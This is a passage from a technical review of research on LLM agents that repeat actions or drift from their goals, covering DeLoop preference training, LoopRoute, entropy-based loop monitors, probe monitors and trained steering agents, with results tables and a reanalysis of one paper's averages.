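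In the server-counting task, the rejected action is the search that kept returning the server at row 3, column 0. The chosen action is the agent's own later call marking that server as visited. Both follow the same history, which ends just before the repeated search, so the agent learns to take the useful action earlier. The procedure doesn't check whether the agent solved the task, and 82.6% of the pairs came from failed runs.

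The training method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). If x is the history, y⁺ the chosen action and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

ℒ = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, σ(u) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), and β is 0.05. Before training, the two models are identical, so the expression in the outer brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls when the chosen action gains probability relative to the rejected one.

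The loss can fall without the escape becoming more likely. In one training log, the average log-probability of the escape fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the repeat fell from −40.6 to −132.6. DeLoop therefore mostly teaches the agent to avoid the repeat. For these averages, the expression in the brackets rises to about 4.25 and the loss falls to 0.01.

Both actions in the pair still matter. When the researchers kept the rejected actions but replaced each escape with one from a different pair, the loop rate fell only to 36.1%. When they trained the model to imitate the escapes without rejecting the repeats, it fell to 37.7%. Training on random pairs of actions from the same runs didn't help. On a separate set of 128 tasks, the loop rate was 69.5% with random pairs and 66.1% without training.

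### What the agent does instead of repeating itself

To find out what the trained model does instead of repeating a call, Chen and colleagues stopped runs at 250 points where the agent had looped, then had each model choose one action. The trained model repeated the earlier call in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6% before training. It took the recorded escape about as often as before (19.2% compared with 20.8%). The largest change was that it submitted a final answer in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%.

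Runs shortened from 15.0 steps to 4.7 because the agent gave an answer sooner. This doesn't seem to have made Qwen3-8B succeed less often. On the 164 tasks where the trained agent needed at most four steps on average, it succeeded in 30.1% of its runs, with an average of 2.7 steps. The untrained agent had the same success rate with an average of 13.0 steps, so most of its extra work on those tasks was useless.

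Stronger training can make the agent stop too soon. With a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but mainly because the agent took so few steps (1.6 per task). It solved 19.3% of tasks.

Even among runs of similar length (11 to 20 steps), DeLoop's default version cut the loop rate from 69.1% to 29.2%. But the training also suppressed some useful repetition. Exact repeats fell from 24.9% of steps to 2.5%, while repeated calls that returned something new fell from 10.6% to 5.8%. At points where calling a tool again was reasonable, the trained agent did so in 36.1% of samples, compared with 51.7% for the original.

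### Other models and environments

The benefits of DeLoop varied between models. All the models in this table summarised their history beyond 4,096 tokens, and each learned from its own runs.

| Model on CodeGym | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
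| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |

The models that solved the most tasks before training also gained the most, although their loop rates fell by less. Perhaps they used the saved steps better. When Qwen3-14B learned from 8,000 pairs taken from Qwen3-8B's runs, its loop rate fell to 9.3%, lower than with its own pairs, but it solved 44.3% of tasks, slightly fewer than before training. Fewer loops alone therefore can't explain the seven points it gained with its own pairs.

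The pairs from other environments support the same conclusion. Alone, they raised Qwen3-8B's success on CodeGym from 25.1% to 31.3% but barely reduced its loops. When they were added to the CodeGym pairs, success was 30.3%, so the mixed version's higher success probably comes from these extra pairs, though it is unclear why they help.

Chen and colleagues also tested the mixed version of Qwen3-8B in other environments, each with its own rule for counting loops.

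| Environment | Loop rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 55.2% → 27.6% | 37.3% → 38.1% |
| Open-AgentRL, the same kind of tasks in another harness | 79.0% → 73.5% | 43.9% → 45.5% |
| AppWorld, simulated apps | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld, simulated science experiments | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |

The training pairs included ALFWorld games other than the test games, some of them run in the Open-AgentRL harness, so only AppWorld and ScienceWorld were completely new. On those two, the agent looped less but solved slightly fewer tasks, and it had solved few before training. On BrowseComp-Plus, an 830-question web research test, the loop rate fell from 22.4% to 1.2% and accuracy stayed the same. The best transfer result came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, trained only on CodeGym pairs. It still looped in 54.5% of ALFWorld runs, down from 64.9%,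 but its success rate rose from 33.6% to 42.5%.

### Step limits, blockers and reminders

A step limit guarantees that a run ends but doesn't help the agent. A tighter limit saves more money but cuts off runs that would have succeeded. Ending CodeGym runs whenever a detector flagged the agent as stuck saved only about two steps per task, and the success rate fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. That drop could be due to chance, but agents do sometimes leave a loop on their own, as every DeLoop pair shows.

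Refusing repeated calls prevents them from running but doesn't stop the agent from choosing them. Qwen3-8B still had to write out each refused call in full, so blocking didn't save any tokens. Blocking is more useful when a repeated call could do damage, such as charging a customer twice.

The blocker and DeLoop work well together. With the blocker on, the DeLoop-trained agent proposed a repeated call in 13.7% of tasks, compared with 71.3% for the untrained agent. The blocker stopped most of the trained agent's repeats, and the loop rate for executed calls fell to 1.3%. The trained agent solved 27.7% of tasks in a single run.

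Telling the agent that it was stuck, or having it criticise its own work, had almost no effect. This fits the WikiRace games, in which models often kept returning to a page after writing that they had already visited it. A stuck agent may need a better idea of what to do next more than a warning.

### Calling a stronger model

LoopRoute, by Yu and colleagues, uses a second model to break loops. When Jev, the fast decision model, is about to take the same action for the third time in the same state, a language model takes over for up to two actions. Jev then continues with an updated history, and the language model can take over again if another loop appears.

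In one household task, Jev had to cool a tomato and put it in the microwave. It skipped the cooling, put the tomato in, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. At step 27 LoopRoute intervened, and the language model opened the microwave and took the tomato out. Jev completed the task at step 34, whereas without help it reached the 100-step limit.

Two control versions show how much of the benefit comes from forbidding repeated actions. In the first, Jev takes its next-best action that hasn't reached the repetition limit. In the second, it chooses again from a list without the forbidden actions. All rows allow 100 actions per task, and the last two use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the language model.

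| Tasks solved | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39% | 54% |
| Jev, next-best action | 88.8% | 62% | 66% |
| Jev, chooses again | 82.8% | 62% | 66% |
| Jev with LoopRoute | 94.8% | 97% | 83% |
| Language model alone | 94.0% | 98% | 92% |

Forbidding repeats helps, but much less than calling the language model. In MapReader, Jev alone exceeded the repetition limit 5,462 times. The two controls reduced this to 42 and 37, and LoopRoute only to 282, but LoopRoute solved 35 more of the 100 tasks than either control. Evidently, Jev could avoid repeating itself and still take many actions that didn't lead to the goal.

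The timing of the help also seems to matter. Yu and colleagues compared LoopRoute with a version that called GLM-5.3 at random moments, for about the same total number of actions. LoopRoute solved 99% of the MapReader tasks, compared with 74% for the random version. In the cooking game, the figures were 86% and 75%. Some of the difference may arise because LoopRoute let GLM-5.3 take two actions in a row, while the random version returned control after each one.

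Averaged over seven language models, LoopRoute cost 71% less in ALFWorld, 31% less in MapReader and 46% less in the cooking game than using the language model throughout. The savings depend on how much the fast model can do on its own. Laya, another decision model, solved no MapReader tasks alone and 88% with LoopRoute, but this took 1,763 requests to the language model, slightly more than the 1,740 needed when the language model was used for everything.

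### Why irreversible actions limit LoopRoute

GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 cooking games on its own but only 83 when it took over from Jev after Jev looped. All 17 failures followed an irreversible action by Jev, such as ruining an ingredient. Jev can make such a mistake before it repeats anything, and a rule that triggers only on a third attempt can't prevent that.

Breaking loops can lead to more irreversible mistakes. With the next-best-action control, Jev ran out of steps in 21 cooking games instead of 43, but it lost 13 through irreversible actions instead of 3. Some games that would have stayed stuck probably continued until Jev made a fatal mistake. A check before irreversible actions could help, and Yu and colleagues suggest it as future work.

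### Warning signs before an action loop

A monitor could intervene earlier if it detected signs of a coming loop. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues measured the entropy of the actions chosen by command-line agents. Entropy began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition started, as the agents' next action became steadily more predictable. Text loops often come with a sudden drop in entropy instead.

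Their monitor compares the entropy of recent actions with values from runs that didn't loop, using the *Mann–Whitney U test*. The test counts how often a value from one group is lower than a value from the other. Suppose the normal values are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the recent ones are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.85. The recent value is lower in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, which suggests a real decline. The test assumes the values are independent, but successive actions in a run are related, so it may overstate the evidence for a decline. An agent doing familiar, routine work could also have low entropy without being about to loop.

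The researchers tested two ways to prevent loops. One adjusts the temperature during the run and the other summarises the history.

| Model | Loop rate, no intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Changing the temperature reduced loops more, but summarising preserved accuracy better in strong models. The benefit from summarising is surprising because it greatly increased looping on CodeGym. One possible reason is that a summary can remove a repetitive pattern the agent has started to copy, whereas on CodeGym the agent often lost results it still needed. Most loops remained with either intervention, so an early warning is useful only if there is an effective way to respond.

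### The Cognitive Companion

Khan and Khan tested two monitors that add guidance to an agent's context when its reasoning seems to be getting worse. One is their language-model judge, and the other is a *probe*, a simple classifier that runs on the agent's hidden states as the agent writes, so it needs no extra model calls.

The probe learned from only the 35 steps that the judge had labelled. It received 2,560 numbers for each step and separated the training examples perfectly at every layer tested. On held-out examples, the best of four layers had an AUC of 0.84, which is probably too high because Khan and Khan used the same results to choose the layer. A second session produced too few degraded examples to calculate an AUC. Some of the training tasks also appeared in the final evaluation.

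That evaluation covered six tasks, such as the liar paradox, designing a startup and choosing a database. The agent attempted each task three times without a monitor and three times with each kind of monitor, and the same model scored its own work. The results are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With three runs per condition, d could easily fall anywhere between about −1.6 and +1.6 even if a monitor had no effect.

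The paper's main conclusion is that monitors help on loop-prone and open-ended tasks but not on structured ones. However, three of the six published averages don't match the results for the individual tasks.

| Tasks | Language model, published | Language model, recalculated | Probe, published | Probe, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-prone | +0.37 | −0.06 | +0.61 | +0.61 |
| Open-ended | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.44 | +0.44 |
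| Structured | −0.29 | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.37 |

On loop-prone tasks, for example, the language-model monitor's individual results are +0.71 for the liar paradox and −0.82 for the ship of Theseus, an average of −0.06. The individual results are probably the correct ones, since they reproduce the paper's overall averages of +0.05 and +0.47. They don't support using the language-model monitor for loop-prone tasks or avoiding the probe for structured ones.

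The evidence on repetition is no stronger. In two early sessions on the liar paradox, the language-model monitor reduced word overlap between steps by 52% to 62%, but its average effect on repetition across the six tasks was almost zero. The probe's average effect was −0.65, which suggests less repetition, but it varied widely between tasks.

Khan and Khan also found that some runs matched or beat the baseline even though the monitor never intervened, which they tentatively call a "presence effect". Random variation is the simplest explanation, since an agent that receives no guidance is doing the same thing as the baseline agent. Random variation could also explain the other differences.

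### Steering an agent back to its task

In the stock-trading tests, a stronger instruction to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift, but it worked less well once the agent had to switch goals. Shen and colleagues instead trained a second agent to intervene when the first spends too long on a subgoal.

Their steering agent first makes a quick judgement about whether to intervene, based on the probabilities it gives to the answers "yes" and "no". The priority of an intervention is

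v = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.1, the priority is 0.75. The chance of an intervention depends on this priority and an adjustable threshold. Here, the steering agent would intervene 75% of the time with a threshold of 0.5, but only 25% of the time with a threshold of 0.9. When it intervenes, it reasons at more length before writing the guidance.

To train the quick judgement, the researchers returned to intermediate points in earlier runs, tried several interventions at each, and compared the final scores with those of runs that continued without help. A point's priority is the average size of the change in score, whether up or down. If the score is 0.5 without help and 0.9 and 0.3 with two interventions, the changes are 0.4 and 0.2, so the priority is 0.3. The quick judgement therefore learns where guidance makes a difference, and a separate part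 of the training teaches the agent to write guidance that helps.

The tests used a search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B and a steering agent based on the stronger Qwen3-8B. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, steering raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 42.7 to 49.4 out of 100. The steering agent intervened less than once per task on average. Without training for this role, it raised the score by only 1.8 points. When it was trained in the same way to plan in advance or to check answers at the end, the gains were about 3.2 and 2.2 points, respectively. Intervening during the run therefore seems to work better than either.

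The trained steering agent also raised the average score of search agents it had not seen in training, by 15.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.9 for Phi-4. On harder tasks with live web search, average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 36.3% on one benchmark and from 16.8% to 23.8% on another, but stayed at 49.5% on a third.

These scores don't show how much drift the steering prevented, because Shen and colleagues didn't measure how often the agents drifted with and without it. A stronger supervisor can also help by supplying ideas or correcting ordinary mistakes. When the steering agent intervened as often as possible, the gain rose to 17.1 points, perhaps because it was doing more of the work itself. A more direct measure of drift would be the number of searches an agent makes on a subject after finding the answer.

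Supervision can also lower performance. In a system of five cooperating agents, an untrained steering agent that intervened at every handoff between agents lowered the average score by 7.1 points and increased the number of turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, the steering agent, still intervening at every handoff, raised the average score by 5.3 points, with 11.9 turns per task.
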